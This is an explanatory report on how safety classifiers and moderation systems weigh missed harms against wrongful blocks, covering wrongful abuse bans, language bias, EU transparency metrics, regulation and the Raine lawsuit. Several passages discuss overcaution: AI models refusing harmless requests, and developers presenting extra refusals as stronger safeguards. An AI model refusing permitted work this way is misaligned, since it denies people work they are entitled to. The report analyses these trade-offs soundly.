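Three companies that tried the classifier early reported different kinds of results. Reviewers at fal, which runs image-generating models for other companies, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualized drawings or animations of children. The first two figures show why no platform should treat a flag as proof, but they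 don't show how many flags were false alarms, because a reviewer may find something illegal that isn't new, or a violation too minor for a ban. Organizations that want the free classifier must have a way to review what it flags and to report abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States.

### Wrongly accused parents and account holders

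In February 2021, Google disabled the account of a father in California who had taken photos of his toddler's genitals for a doctor. The father, identified only as Mark, lost his emails, contacts, phone plan and the pictures of his son's first years, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Police in San Francisco obtained warrants for his messages, photos, internet searches and location data, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark appealed to Google again with the police report, but Gizmodo reports that Google turned him down again. The New York Times, which broke the story in August 2022, found a second father in much the same position.

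A more accurate image classifier might not have helped Mark, because an abuser and a worried parent can take the same photo. The evidence that cleared him was about why he took the photo, and Google had that evidence when it refused his last appeal.

Google made over 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts as a result, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). The number of innocent account holders can't be calculated without an error rate, but if Google was right about 99% of the accounts it disabled, about 2,700 account holders were innocent.

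In December 2022, the Times reported that Google was changing its appeals process. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*, a blog post that quotes the Times reporter Kashmir Hill, describes a mother who spent weeks finding out why Google had accused her. Her nine-year-old son had uploaded a video to YouTube from one of her old phones. Google now reviews each appeal up to twice, accepts more information the second time, and closes any further appeals. If the user succeeds, it restores the account. Mark learned of the police's conclusion ten months after the investigation began, and someone in his position today could easily have used up both appeals by then.

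Users of Meta's platforms made similar complaints in 2025. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that tens of thousands of people said Meta had wrongly banned them, many for child sexual exploitation, and that more than 500 had contacted the BBC. They described losing photos and businesses, and some feared a visit from the police. These complaints don't prove that the users were innocent or establish an error rate, but Meta did admit some individual mistakes.

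Meta disabled the Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts of David, a user from Aberdeen, on June 4 and rejected his appeal. After journalists raised the case on July 3, the company restored his account within hours and apologized, Arise News reports. The quick reversal suggests that nobody had looked at his appeal carefully. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary who used Instagram for work, told CTV News that he had waited about 130 days for an answer to his appeal. Reaching a human reviewer often required Meta Verified, a paid subscription, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*. People with money or a journalist's attention therefore had a better chance of getting a mistake corrected, so lasting harm is spread even more unevenly than flags.

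Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame* quotes a South Korean lawmaker, Minhee Choi, who said that Meta's Korean office had told her about a global crackdown on child sexual exploitation. Either a lower threshold during a crackdown or a technical fault would explain a wave of wrongful bans.

A milder first response can reduce the harm from a wrongful flag without changing the classifier. When OpenAI detects an attempt to find abusive material through ChatGPT, it now shows a warning, deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. An innocent user who triggers this once loses a day's access, while Mark lost years of emails and photos. But a milder response also gives some real offenders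 another chance.

### Dialects and languages

Researchers found uneven errors in text moderation well before the current generation of AI models. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Classifiers trained on popular hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets.

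The training labels already contained the bias, because annotators tended to rate tweets in the dialect as more toxic. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

A company could measure errors for each dialect and still miss this bias, because a test that uses the same biased labels counts these mistakes as correct. Before comparing error rates, the company needs people who speak the dialect to check the labels. The 2019 results are weak evidence about today's classifiers, which use much more capable language models, but a more capable model can still learn the bias if it is trained on biased labels.

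More recent tests found large differences for languages other than English. Llama Guard 3 made far fewer errors of both kinds on Taiwanese prompts after Chu and colleagues trained it on local examples. Taiwanese users of the original classifier were therefore in the same position as the users of Language B.

Qwen3Guard's strict mode had a false-positive rate about 12 times as high in the Polish test as in the Taiwanese one. Language can't explain all of this gap, since one test used requests to an AI model and the other used posts. Translating the same examples into each language would make the comparison fairer, but it would leave out local slang and politics, the main source of Qwen3Guard's false alarms in Taiwan.

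OpenAI reported that its 2024 moderation model was more accurate than the previous one across forty languages. However, a classifier can improve in every language and still be much less accurate in some than in others.

Running classifiers in sequence can make a language gap harder to fix. OpenAI internally uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content a slower reasoning model should assess. If the small classifiers miss many harmful posts in some language, a better reasoning model won't catch them.

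### Separate thresholds or better data

The social network in the example could respond to its errors in Language B in several ways:

| Response | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Posts for staff to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same threshold | 40 | 240 | 0 |
| Use a lower threshold for Language B | 10 | 1,210 | 0 |
| Have staff check the slightly suspicious posts | 10 | 240 | 1,000 |
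| Make the classifier as good as in Language A | 10 | 60 | 0 |

(The third row assumes that the staff make no mistakes.)

A lower threshold for Language B equalizes the misses and can be applied the same day. But it makes the gap in wrongful removals far wider, with 1,210 in Language B against 60 in Language A. No threshold makes both error rates as low in Language B as they are in Language A, because the classifier can't separate harmful from harmless posts in Language B well enough. The network could also equalize misses by catching fewer harmful posts in Language A, but that would harm one group without helping the other.

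A classifier for child abuse images that used a lower threshold for Black children would find more abuse, but it would also flag more innocent pictures of them. Parents take many of those pictures, so more Black parents would risk being accused, as Mark was. The classifier would also have to guess each child's race, and would sometimes guess wrong. Many people would object on principle to guessing children's race, even to protect them.

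A defender of a single threshold can argue that it treats equal risks equally. If two images each have a 5% chance of showing abuse, it is hard to justify flagging only one because of the child's race. This argument requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group. Suppose images with a 5% chance of showing abuse score 0.05 for most groups, but only 0.02 for Black children. Under a single threshold, an image of a Black child would then need stronger evidence of abuse to be flagged. A separate threshold or a correction to the scores would remove this double standard.

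The recall figures can't show whether OpenAI's classifier gives images of Black children scores that are too low or is worse at separating abusive images of them from innocent ones. To find out, OpenAI could take images from each group with scores just below the threshold and compare the share that show abuse. If the share is higher for Black children, correcting their scores would help. If the shares are the same, the classifier needs to get better at separating the images, and lowering the threshold would only reduce misses by adding false accusations.

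Better training data can reduce both errors, as it did in Taiwan. OpenAI tried this on an earlier version of its text moderation model. It wrote templates that tend to sound hateful, such as a statement that some subject is selfish, and filled in either a demographic group or a random object like a blanket. It labeled the sentences about groups as hateful and the sentences about objects as safe. Adding 69,000 of these examples somewhat reduced the model's bias and raised the area under its precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

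Developers can't easily do the same for images of child abuse, which are illegal to possess in most countries, let alone generate for training. OpenAI had to rely on restricted data from past cases held by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Past cases could be unbalanced, because they include only abuse that someone detected. If earlier tools also missed more images of Black children, a classifier trained on what those tools found would have fewer such images to learn from. Collecting better data also takes time, during which the classifier keeps missing images.

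In the meantime, a platform can use a lower threshold to select posts for staff review and keep the higher one for bans and removals. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly suggests that teams send content they know a classifier handles poorly to human review. In the example, the staff would read 1,000 posts in Language B to find 30 harmful ones. That is reasonable if a miss is serious, but strangers would read far more of what people write in Language B, and the network would have to hire reviewers who understand it. Reviewing child abuse images also exposes staff to traumatic material, which limits how far a platform can lower the review threshold.

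## Who answers for the trade-off in companies and in law

When a platform bans an innocent parent or misses an image of abuse, the error usually results from choices by several people, often at more than one company. Policy staff write the rules, annotators apply them, engineers set the weight and the threshold, and an executive approves the launch. Another company may then buy the classifier and leave its settings unchanged. The law mostly holds the company that runs the service responsible. EU law gives users ways to challenge a wrongful removal, while in the United States the heaviest legal pressure on AI companies comes from people who say a company failed to stop a harm.

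### From the policy team to the customer

Everyone in this chain can make a reasonable decision without anyone deciding how many wrongful blocks are acceptable to prevent one miss. Suppose a policy team tells annotators to mark doubtful requests as harmful, which doubles the odds that a borderline request gets a harmful label. One engineer trains with a loss weight of 20 on harmful examples, and another lowers the threshold to 0.3 to meet a recall target. For borderline requests, these choices together weight a miss about 93 times as heavily as a wrongful block (2 × 20 × 0.7/0.3). The executive who approves the launch may see only that recall is 95%.

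Companies have documented some of the decisions behind this trade-off. Chunghwa Telecom's annotators weighed the two errors as they labeled prompts, Anthropic's researchers chose the limits on refusals for its 2025 classifiers, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra sufficient. But OpenAI's approval doesn't show that anyone accepted a particular number of wrongful blocks, because a filter that blocked every biology question would also be sufficient to prevent misuse.

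Responsibility is most easily lost when one company builds the classifier and another uses it. An app developer who uses OpenAI's free moderation service doesn't know its thresholds, and OpenAI may not know whether the app is for schoolchildren or crime novelists. If the app wrongly deletes a chapter of a novel, each can blame the other, because OpenAI chose what to flag and the developer chose to delete flagged text.

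Individual executives rarely appear in these accounts. Mark Zuckerberg is an exception because he announced Meta's higher bar for removals himself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is another. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued him and the company in 2025. They allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

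A court can usually hold a company liable without working out which employee chose a threshold, but the company needs to know if it wants to fix the mistake.

### What EU law requires of platforms

The EU's main law on content moderation is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Five of its articles bear directly on classifier errors:

- Article 15 makes companies report on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools, as Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces it. Small companies are exempt.
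- Article 17 makes a service that hosts users' content explain each restriction to the user, and say whether it used automation.
- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software.
- Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform.
- Article 37 makes very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, pay for an independent audit every year.

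The complaint rules cover both kinds of error. A user can complain about a removed post, and someone who reported an illegal post can complain if the platform left it up.

eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes, in a period when they reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. This is not the platforms' general error rate, because people are more likely to pursue a dispute they think they can win. The number of cases is also tiny compared with the 630 million explanations of moderation decisions that eight large platforms sent to a public EU database in the second half of 2025.

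These rights fit removed posts better than chatbot refusals. Article 17 covers restrictions on information that a user has provided, and an AI model that declines to answer a question hasn't taken anything down. A biologist whose question Claude refuses to answer would probably struggle to use Article 17.

### The first comparable error rates, which are hard to compare

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) filled this gap with a template in which companies must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of classifier. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by language. Their first reports using the template covered the second half of 2025.

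Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures from eight platforms. The last column below is a calculation from those figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
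| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

If a platform measured accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) on the same set of content, the three figures determine how much of that content broke the rules. For each violating item, the classifier makes 1 − R misses and R × (1 − P)/P false alarms on average. Together these must add up to the overall error rate, 1 − A, so the violating share is

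(1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P)/P].

The results range from under 1% to 96%, so the platforms apparently tested on very different kinds of content. A classifier that flagged everything in a sample like TikTok's would have a precision of about 96%, close to the 97.6% TikTok reported. Flagging nothing in a sample like YouTube's would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%.

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures can't all describe the same set of content, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 89.6% or higher. Snapchat may have averaged the figures over several countries or classifiers, or made a mistake. Other platforms may have averaged theirs too, which would make the implied shares in their rows unreliable.

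Taken at face value, YouTube's recall means its systems caught about three in every 2,000 violating items. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, so it may have defined recall in an unusual way.

The Commission may have added to the confusion by asking, in its instructions, for recall "for automatically removed content". A miss is content that the classifier did not remove, so a platform that checked only its removals would find no misses. To estimate recall, it also has to check a sample of what it left up, and the Commission lets each platform describe its own method instead of prescribing one.

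The breakdown by language was no better. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Figures by country aren't a good substitute, since a classifier that fails on Hungarian posts in Romania could still look accurate for Romania as a whole.

The reports also conflict with what platforms tell individual users. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the EU database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. *Trading nuance for scale?* describes the same kind of mismatch at X before the new template was introduced, so the template didn't fix the problem. A user reading one of these explanations could wrongly conclude that a person had considered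 the post.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy, a former data scientist at Canva, argues that the DSA mostly requires the wrong numbers. Davy gives the example of Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals rose, but it doesn't show by how much, because many people with a good case never appeal. Davy calls the accuracy figures that platforms have published "essentially meaningless". The Commission's template is better than Davy implies, since it includes precision and recall, but the first reports to use it largely support Davy's complaint.

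The template also comes close to requiring companies to say who made the trade-off. Companies must describe in words the "parameters set" for their automated tools and give a high-level account of how they govern moderation. The Commission encourages the largest ones to explain how they make moderation decisions. A platform could use these fields to state a threshold and name the team that chose it, but it could also meet the requirements with general statements.

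Independent audits could catch inconsistent figures. Zornetta (2026) considers them one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because outsiders previously had no way to verify what platforms reported. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 21 platforms and two search engines that auditors had reported on by January 2026. According to Davy, though, the early audit reports hardly consider how to measure whether moderation works.

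Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and barriers to researchers' access to data, not for how many posts X wrongly removed or left up.

### Ofcom's balance and the EU AI Act

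In Britain, Ofcom comes closer to regulating the operating point itself. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, and its codes of practice ask certain services to compare images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Some fingerprints also match altered copies, so a provider has to decide how close a match must be. Ofcom recommends an appropriate balance between precision and recall that takes account of:

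- the risk of abuse images on the service, including what the provider knows about how common they are
- the share of detected content that turns out to be a false positive
- how well the provider's other systems and processes identify those false positives.

These are sensible factors, since a false match does much less damage if staff catch it before the provider closes an account. But Ofcom doesn't say how many false matches should count as much as one miss, so a provider that uses 5 and another that uses 500 could both call their settings balanced.

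In June 2025, Ofcom proposed going further by requiring services to consider using technology to detect abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted, as well as terrorism, fraud and material encouraging suicide. This would apply only if the available tools were accurate, effective and unbiased enough. Detecting new material usually requires a classifier, so the standard for "accurate enough" would largely determine how missed material is weighed against false alarms.

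The EU's AI Act covers wrongful blocks in much less detail. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice lists filters and refusal training as possible safeguards, and calls for safeguards to withstand attack. The code doesn't limit wrongful refusals or specifically require developers to report them. The act requires accuracy figures for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but content moderation isn't on the high-risk list.

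A developer could therefore miss fewer harmful requests by refusing far more harmless ones, and present this under the code as a stronger safeguard. The developer could also publish its false-positive rate, but the code doesn't reward it for doing so.

### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process.

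In December, the companies agreed that each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by then. They have not set a date for the auditors to finish.

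The accord probably covers some classifier errors, since its controls include "detection" and a filter for biology requests detects misuse. But the quoted terms do not mention wrongful blocks or error rates. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could have passed Claude Fable 5's first biology classifier, because Anthropic intended it to block most biology questions.

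An auditor could reach the same verdict on a filter that missed a lot, if the company had meant to be lenient. To judge the trade-off itself, the auditor would need a target set in advance for both kinds of error. The minimum standards due in January could include one, but the terms don't require it.

Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the accord's audit terms a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair because a company that can choose its own auditor and standard has a good deal of influence over the result.

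### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their case is unusual because it includes moderation scores for one user's messages. According to Tech Policy Press, the suit states that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline "but never stopped" it.

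If those scores were calibrated, at least about 100 of the 181 messages would contain self-harm content. The other 196 flagged messages scored 50% or lower, so the flagging threshold already put more weight on avoiding misses than on avoiding false alarms. On this account, the classifier worked, and the failure came afterwards, when nothing interrupted the conversations. Lowering the threshold would have produced more flags, but the family's complaint is that OpenAI didn't act on the ones it had.

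OpenAI has acknowledged a different weakness. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the company describing gaps in which "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". Such underestimates may well happen in other conversations, but they wouldn't explain inaction on 23 messages that scored above 90%.

The family later also alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before Adam's death (Ostrovsky, 2025). If they can prove it, they will have shown that the trade-off was changed deliberately, and a deliberate change is much easier to blame on someone than a default that nobody examined.

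OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. This argument is mainly about cause, and it could be right even if OpenAI's systems should have done more. A court may have to consider both questions.

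KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that families' cases against OpenAI were still before a San Francisco court in late 2026, and that it was unsettled whether the law makes the company responsible.

Among other changes, the Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically whenever someone discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. Such a rule might save lives, but it would also cut off novelists, nurses, worried parents and some people in distress who are using the conversation to talk themselves out of acting. For that last group, a wrongful block could be dangerous, so a simple ratio of wrongful blocks to misses doesn't capture the harm. Keeping the person talking and connecting them with a human would avoid some of it.

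The case also gives companies mixed incentives. A log of high scores can be evidence that a company was warned of a danger and did nothing. That gives companies a good reason to act on high scores, but they could also protect themselves by keeping fewer records of them, which would make both kinds of error harder to study.

In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought further cases against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

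### Which errors bring pressure

Lawsuits like these change the cost ratio that makes financial sense for a company. Suppose a company loses 10 cents in business when it interrupts a harmless conversation. Each dangerous conversation it fails to interrupt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $10 million judgment, an expected loss of $1,000. A company that considered only money would use a ratio of 10,000 to 1 and interrupt any conversation with more than a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. If annoyed customers began to leave and each false alarm cost $10, the ratio would fall to 100 to 1. Neither ratio includes harm to users unless it leads to a lawsuit or a cancelled subscription.

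The pressure and the available remedies differ a great deal from one error to another:

| Error | Main pressure on the company | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model fails to act on signs of self-harm | Lawsuits and press coverage | The person or their family can sue, with uncertain prospects |
| A classifier misses a new abuse image | Regulators and press coverage | Often nothing, because the victim may never learn of the miss |
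| A platform wrongly removes a post in the EU | The DSA | Complain for free, then go to an outside body |
| A US platform wrongly closes an account | Occasional press coverage | Use the company's own appeal process |
| An AI model wrongly refuses a request | Complaints and lost customers | Rephrase the request or try another model |

US law on child abuse images favors flagging. A company that finds apparent abuse material and knowingly fails to report it faces a large fine. If it reports an innocent photo in good faith, federal law protects it from most lawsuits over the report. The protection has a sensible purpose, since companies that feared lawsuits would report less real abuse. But it leaves someone like Mark, the father who lost his Google account over photos for a doctor, with little recourse beyond Google's appeals process.

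For ordinary posts, US law treats missed threats and wrongful removals more evenly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most suits over what their users post and over what the platforms remove. The target of a threat that a classifier missed usually cannot recover anything from the platform, and neither can the author of a wrongly deleted post. It is less clear whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answers, which is one reason AI companies face more legal risk from misses than social networks have faced.

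Government pressure can also lead companies to filter more or less strictly. Anthropic added a stricter filter to Fable 5 after the US export controls, while Meta raised its threshold for removing content after years of complaints about censorship, including from politicians.

Wrongful blocks can put strong pressure on a company when many customers notice and complain. Biologists and programmers are well placed to complain because they can tell when a refusal is absurd, they can switch to other models, and journalists quote them. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier within two months of launching Fable 5, though no lawsuit or regulator required it.

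People affected by either error have the least influence when they are few, can't prove what happened or don't know a classifier was involved. This describes many people whom a platform wrongly accuses of abusing children, who may be too ashamed to complain in public. It also describes speakers of a language the classifier handles badly, and children whose abuse it misses. No law required OpenAI to publish the model card that revealed the racial gap in its image classifier.

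## Ways to choose the cost ratio openly

A company can ask the people affected by a classifier how bad each kind of error is, let communities choose for themselves, or publish a limit on one kind of error and minimize the other. Researchers and volunteers have tried all of these, though mostly on social media posts, Wikipedia edits and medical tests.

### Asking people how bad each error is

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, asked social media users to judge an imaginary platform called SocialNet. In the main study, 136 participants each saw 40 tweets, half of them hateful. SocialNet classified some correctly and some wrongly, and left others up for a moderator to check within 24 hours. Participants said whether they agreed with each decision, and how strongly.

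Half of the participants could answer with any positive number, a method called magnitude estimation. Someone who considers one mistake three times as bad as another can give it a number three times as large. The other half used a scale from 1 to 100. These were the average ratings, with disagreement counted as negative:

| SocialNet's decision | Any number (rescaled) | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches a hateful post | 18.15 | 77.00 |
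| Leaves a harmless post alone | 36.32 | 86.31 |
| Flags a harmless post | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Misses a hateful post | −28.08 | −62.43 |
| Sends a post to a moderator | −4.82 | −16.37 |

The simplest cost ratio is 28.08 divided by 16.69, which makes a miss about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful flag. The platform should then flag posts with more than a 37% chance of being hateful. But Elkan defines the loss from an error as the difference between getting a case wrong and getting it right. By that definition, the loss is 18.15 + 28.08 = 46.23 for a miss and 36.32 + 16.69 = 53.01 for a wrongful flag. The ratio falls to 0.87, and the cutoff rises to 53%. On the scale from 1 to 100, the two calculations give ratios of about 1.2 and 1.0.

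Users in a study by Lammerts and colleagues rated missed hate speech as worse than a wrongful flag. The researchers nevertheless conclude that users mind a wrongful flag more, and compare this to Blackstone's principle. Their conclusion holds only if one also counts the value of correct decisions, and then only for ratings made by magnitude estimation.

Disagreement about the tweets may also have distorted the ratio. A participant who thinks a tweet is harmless will object when SocialNet "correctly" flags it, which lowers the value they assign to correct flags. The ratio also depends on the penalty. In a pilot study, SocialNet removed flagged posts, and participants' answers varied a lot. The researchers then had SocialNet move flagged posts lower in the feed instead, and explained the consequences in more detail. Their figures are therefore little evidence of how people would judge deleting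 posts or banning users.

The researchers also used the survey to calculate when a classifier should hand a post to a moderator. When they counted the value of correct decisions, the best policy was to accept nearly all of the classifier's decisions. They then set that value to zero, reasoning that users expect correct decisions anyway. For three classifiers, the best policy then sent 20% to 32% of posts to moderators on familiar data, and at least 98% on data from another source. The participants' answers were the same in both calculations, so this large difference came from the researchers' choice of what to count.

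### Choosing whose judgments count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that lets developers decide whose views count, instead of relying on a majority vote. The model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment's toxicity, from 0 to 4. The developer then specifies who fills 12 jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators drawn at random, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and takes the median of those averages. A comment counts as toxic if the median is above 1.

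Suppose the model predicts that women would rate a comment 1.6 and men would rate it 0.6. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.1, so the system labels the comment toxic. With four women and eight men, the average is about 0.93 and the comment stays up. The system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which shows a developer how much the decision depends on the jury's makeup.

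Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch communities to design juries, and could analyze 16 of the designs. The annotators in the original dataset were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, and using them changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. Gordon and colleagues' model also predicted individual ratings better than an ordinary classifier did. For Black annotators, its average error was 0.65 points, compared with 1.12 for the ordinary classifier.

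A jury's composition doesn't settle how bad each error is. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 1.5 would make every jury more lenient. The jurors are also only predictions, so they can't hear an argument and change their minds. And a company could pick whichever jury gives the results it wants. Still, outsiders can understand and dispute a list of 12 seats much more easily than a majority vote among unknown annotators.

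### Letting a community decide

Wikipedia's volunteers have been choosing thresholds for years. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, built ORES, a service that scored how likely each edit was to have damaged an article. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) report in *ORES* that the service's engineers set the thresholds at first, but the volunteers who built editing tools kept needing new ones. The engineers then let volunteers request a threshold by stating a goal.

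For example, someone building a bot that undoes edits automatically could request "maximum recall @ precision >= 0.9". ORES would return the threshold that caught the most damage while at least 90% of flagged edits were damaging. Someone building a tool that only shows edits to human reviewers could request the threshold that catches at least 75% of damaging edits while giving reviewers as few edits as possible to read. For English Wikipedia, ORES returned a threshold of 0.32 for that request. Out of 1,000 edits, reviewers would read about 110, find about 25 damaging ones and miss about eight.

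Stating a goal works even if the scores aren't calibrated. If a score of 0.32 meant a 32% chance of damage, at least 32% of the flagged edits would be damaging, but only 23% were. A volunteer who calculated a threshold from a cost ratio would therefore have got the wrong one. The goal also remains usable after retraining, because a tool can send the same request again whenever the engineers update the model. But volunteers need to understand terms like recall, and many are self-taught programmers. *PreCall* (2019) proposes a visual interface to help them choose.

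Some errors need a better model instead of a different threshold. Editors at Italian Wikipedia collected ORES's false alarms on a public page and sorted them by theme. They found that the model treated "ha", which is Italian for "has", as laughter. The engineers removed the word from a list of informal language, and the model clearly improved.

Wikimedia's newer tool, Automoderator, undoes suspicious edits without waiting for a person. Each language edition decides whether to use it. Turkish Wikipedia's process included a small public deliberation about this automated filter. *Enable AutoModerator on tr.wiki*, an entry in Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work, lists the steps, which began with a community discussion to reach consensus and included a page for reporting mistakes.

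Turkish Wikipedia used a threshold of 0.99 for Automoderator. In July 2024, Automoderator undid 39 edits there and people undid 4,874, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyse the reverts on trwiki that were not reverted by Automoderator*. Editors later reversed about 7% of Automoderator's reverts and 10% of those by people. Because 7% of 39 is about three edits, the true rate for Automoderator could be from about 2% to 21%. A proposed version of this measure on Wikimedia Phabricator also excludes cases where the original author restores the edit, so reverting a newcomer's good edit would count as a mistake only if someone else restored it.

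If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.99 would imply that a wrongful revert is 99 times as bad as a miss, and at most 1% of reverts would be wrong. The measured rate of 7% suggests that the scores were too high and the real ratio was below 99 to 1. Accepting many more misses to avoid wrongful reverts makes sense on Wikipedia, because a person will probably undo whatever vandalism Automoderator leaves, but an AI company can't take back an answer that has already helped someone make a weapon.

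For a newer model, Wikimedia planned to let administrators enter any threshold from 0.85 to 1. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator* advises them to start at a high value such as 0.99 and lower it as they check for false positives. In December 2025, the developers postponed the update until at least January. Wikimedia still makes part of the decision by setting the lower limit at 0.85. Communities can also refuse the tool, and Ukrainian Wikipedia switched it off after reviewing its false positives.

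A community vote can still neglect people outside the community. A developer on Wikimedia Phabricator describes Automoderator's older model as biased against unregistered editors, who are probably less likely to join a discussion about its settings. ORES also treated them differently. In one example, it gave an edit a 6.1% chance of being damaging if the author was registered and 8.8% if not. Unregistered editors may cause more damage on average, but a careful one can still have a good edit undone by a bot.

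People choosing a threshold also need information about the errors it will produce. In *AI flagging too sensitive*, Shauny, who administers a forum that runs on Discourse software, describes a toxicity filter that flagged a post for calling a TV episode "silly". Shauny raised the threshold from 80 to 90 but could find no documentation of what the numbers meant. An ORES user would at least have seen the expected recall and precision.

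### Letting each user decide

A platform could also let each user choose how much hostile content to see. This suits insults and crude jokes because, as with a spam filter, both kinds of error affect the person who chose the setting. One user could accept 20 wrongful blocks to avoid one insult and another could accept none, without the two having to agree.

Personal settings don't work when a miss harms someone else. If a stranger posts your home address, your filter can hide the post from you, but anyone with a looser filter can still read it and come to your house. Someone who wants to build a weapon would choose the loosest setting available, and the victims would have no say. For these harms, somebody has to set a minimum level of protection for everyone, and users can reasonably choose only whether they want more.

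### Limiting one kind of error

People who can't agree on a cost ratio may find it easier to agree on a limit, such as wrongly flagging no more than 5% of harmless posts. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts methods that require a cost for each type of error with Neyman-Pearson classification, which requires only a limit on the rate of one type of error and then minimizes the rate of the other.

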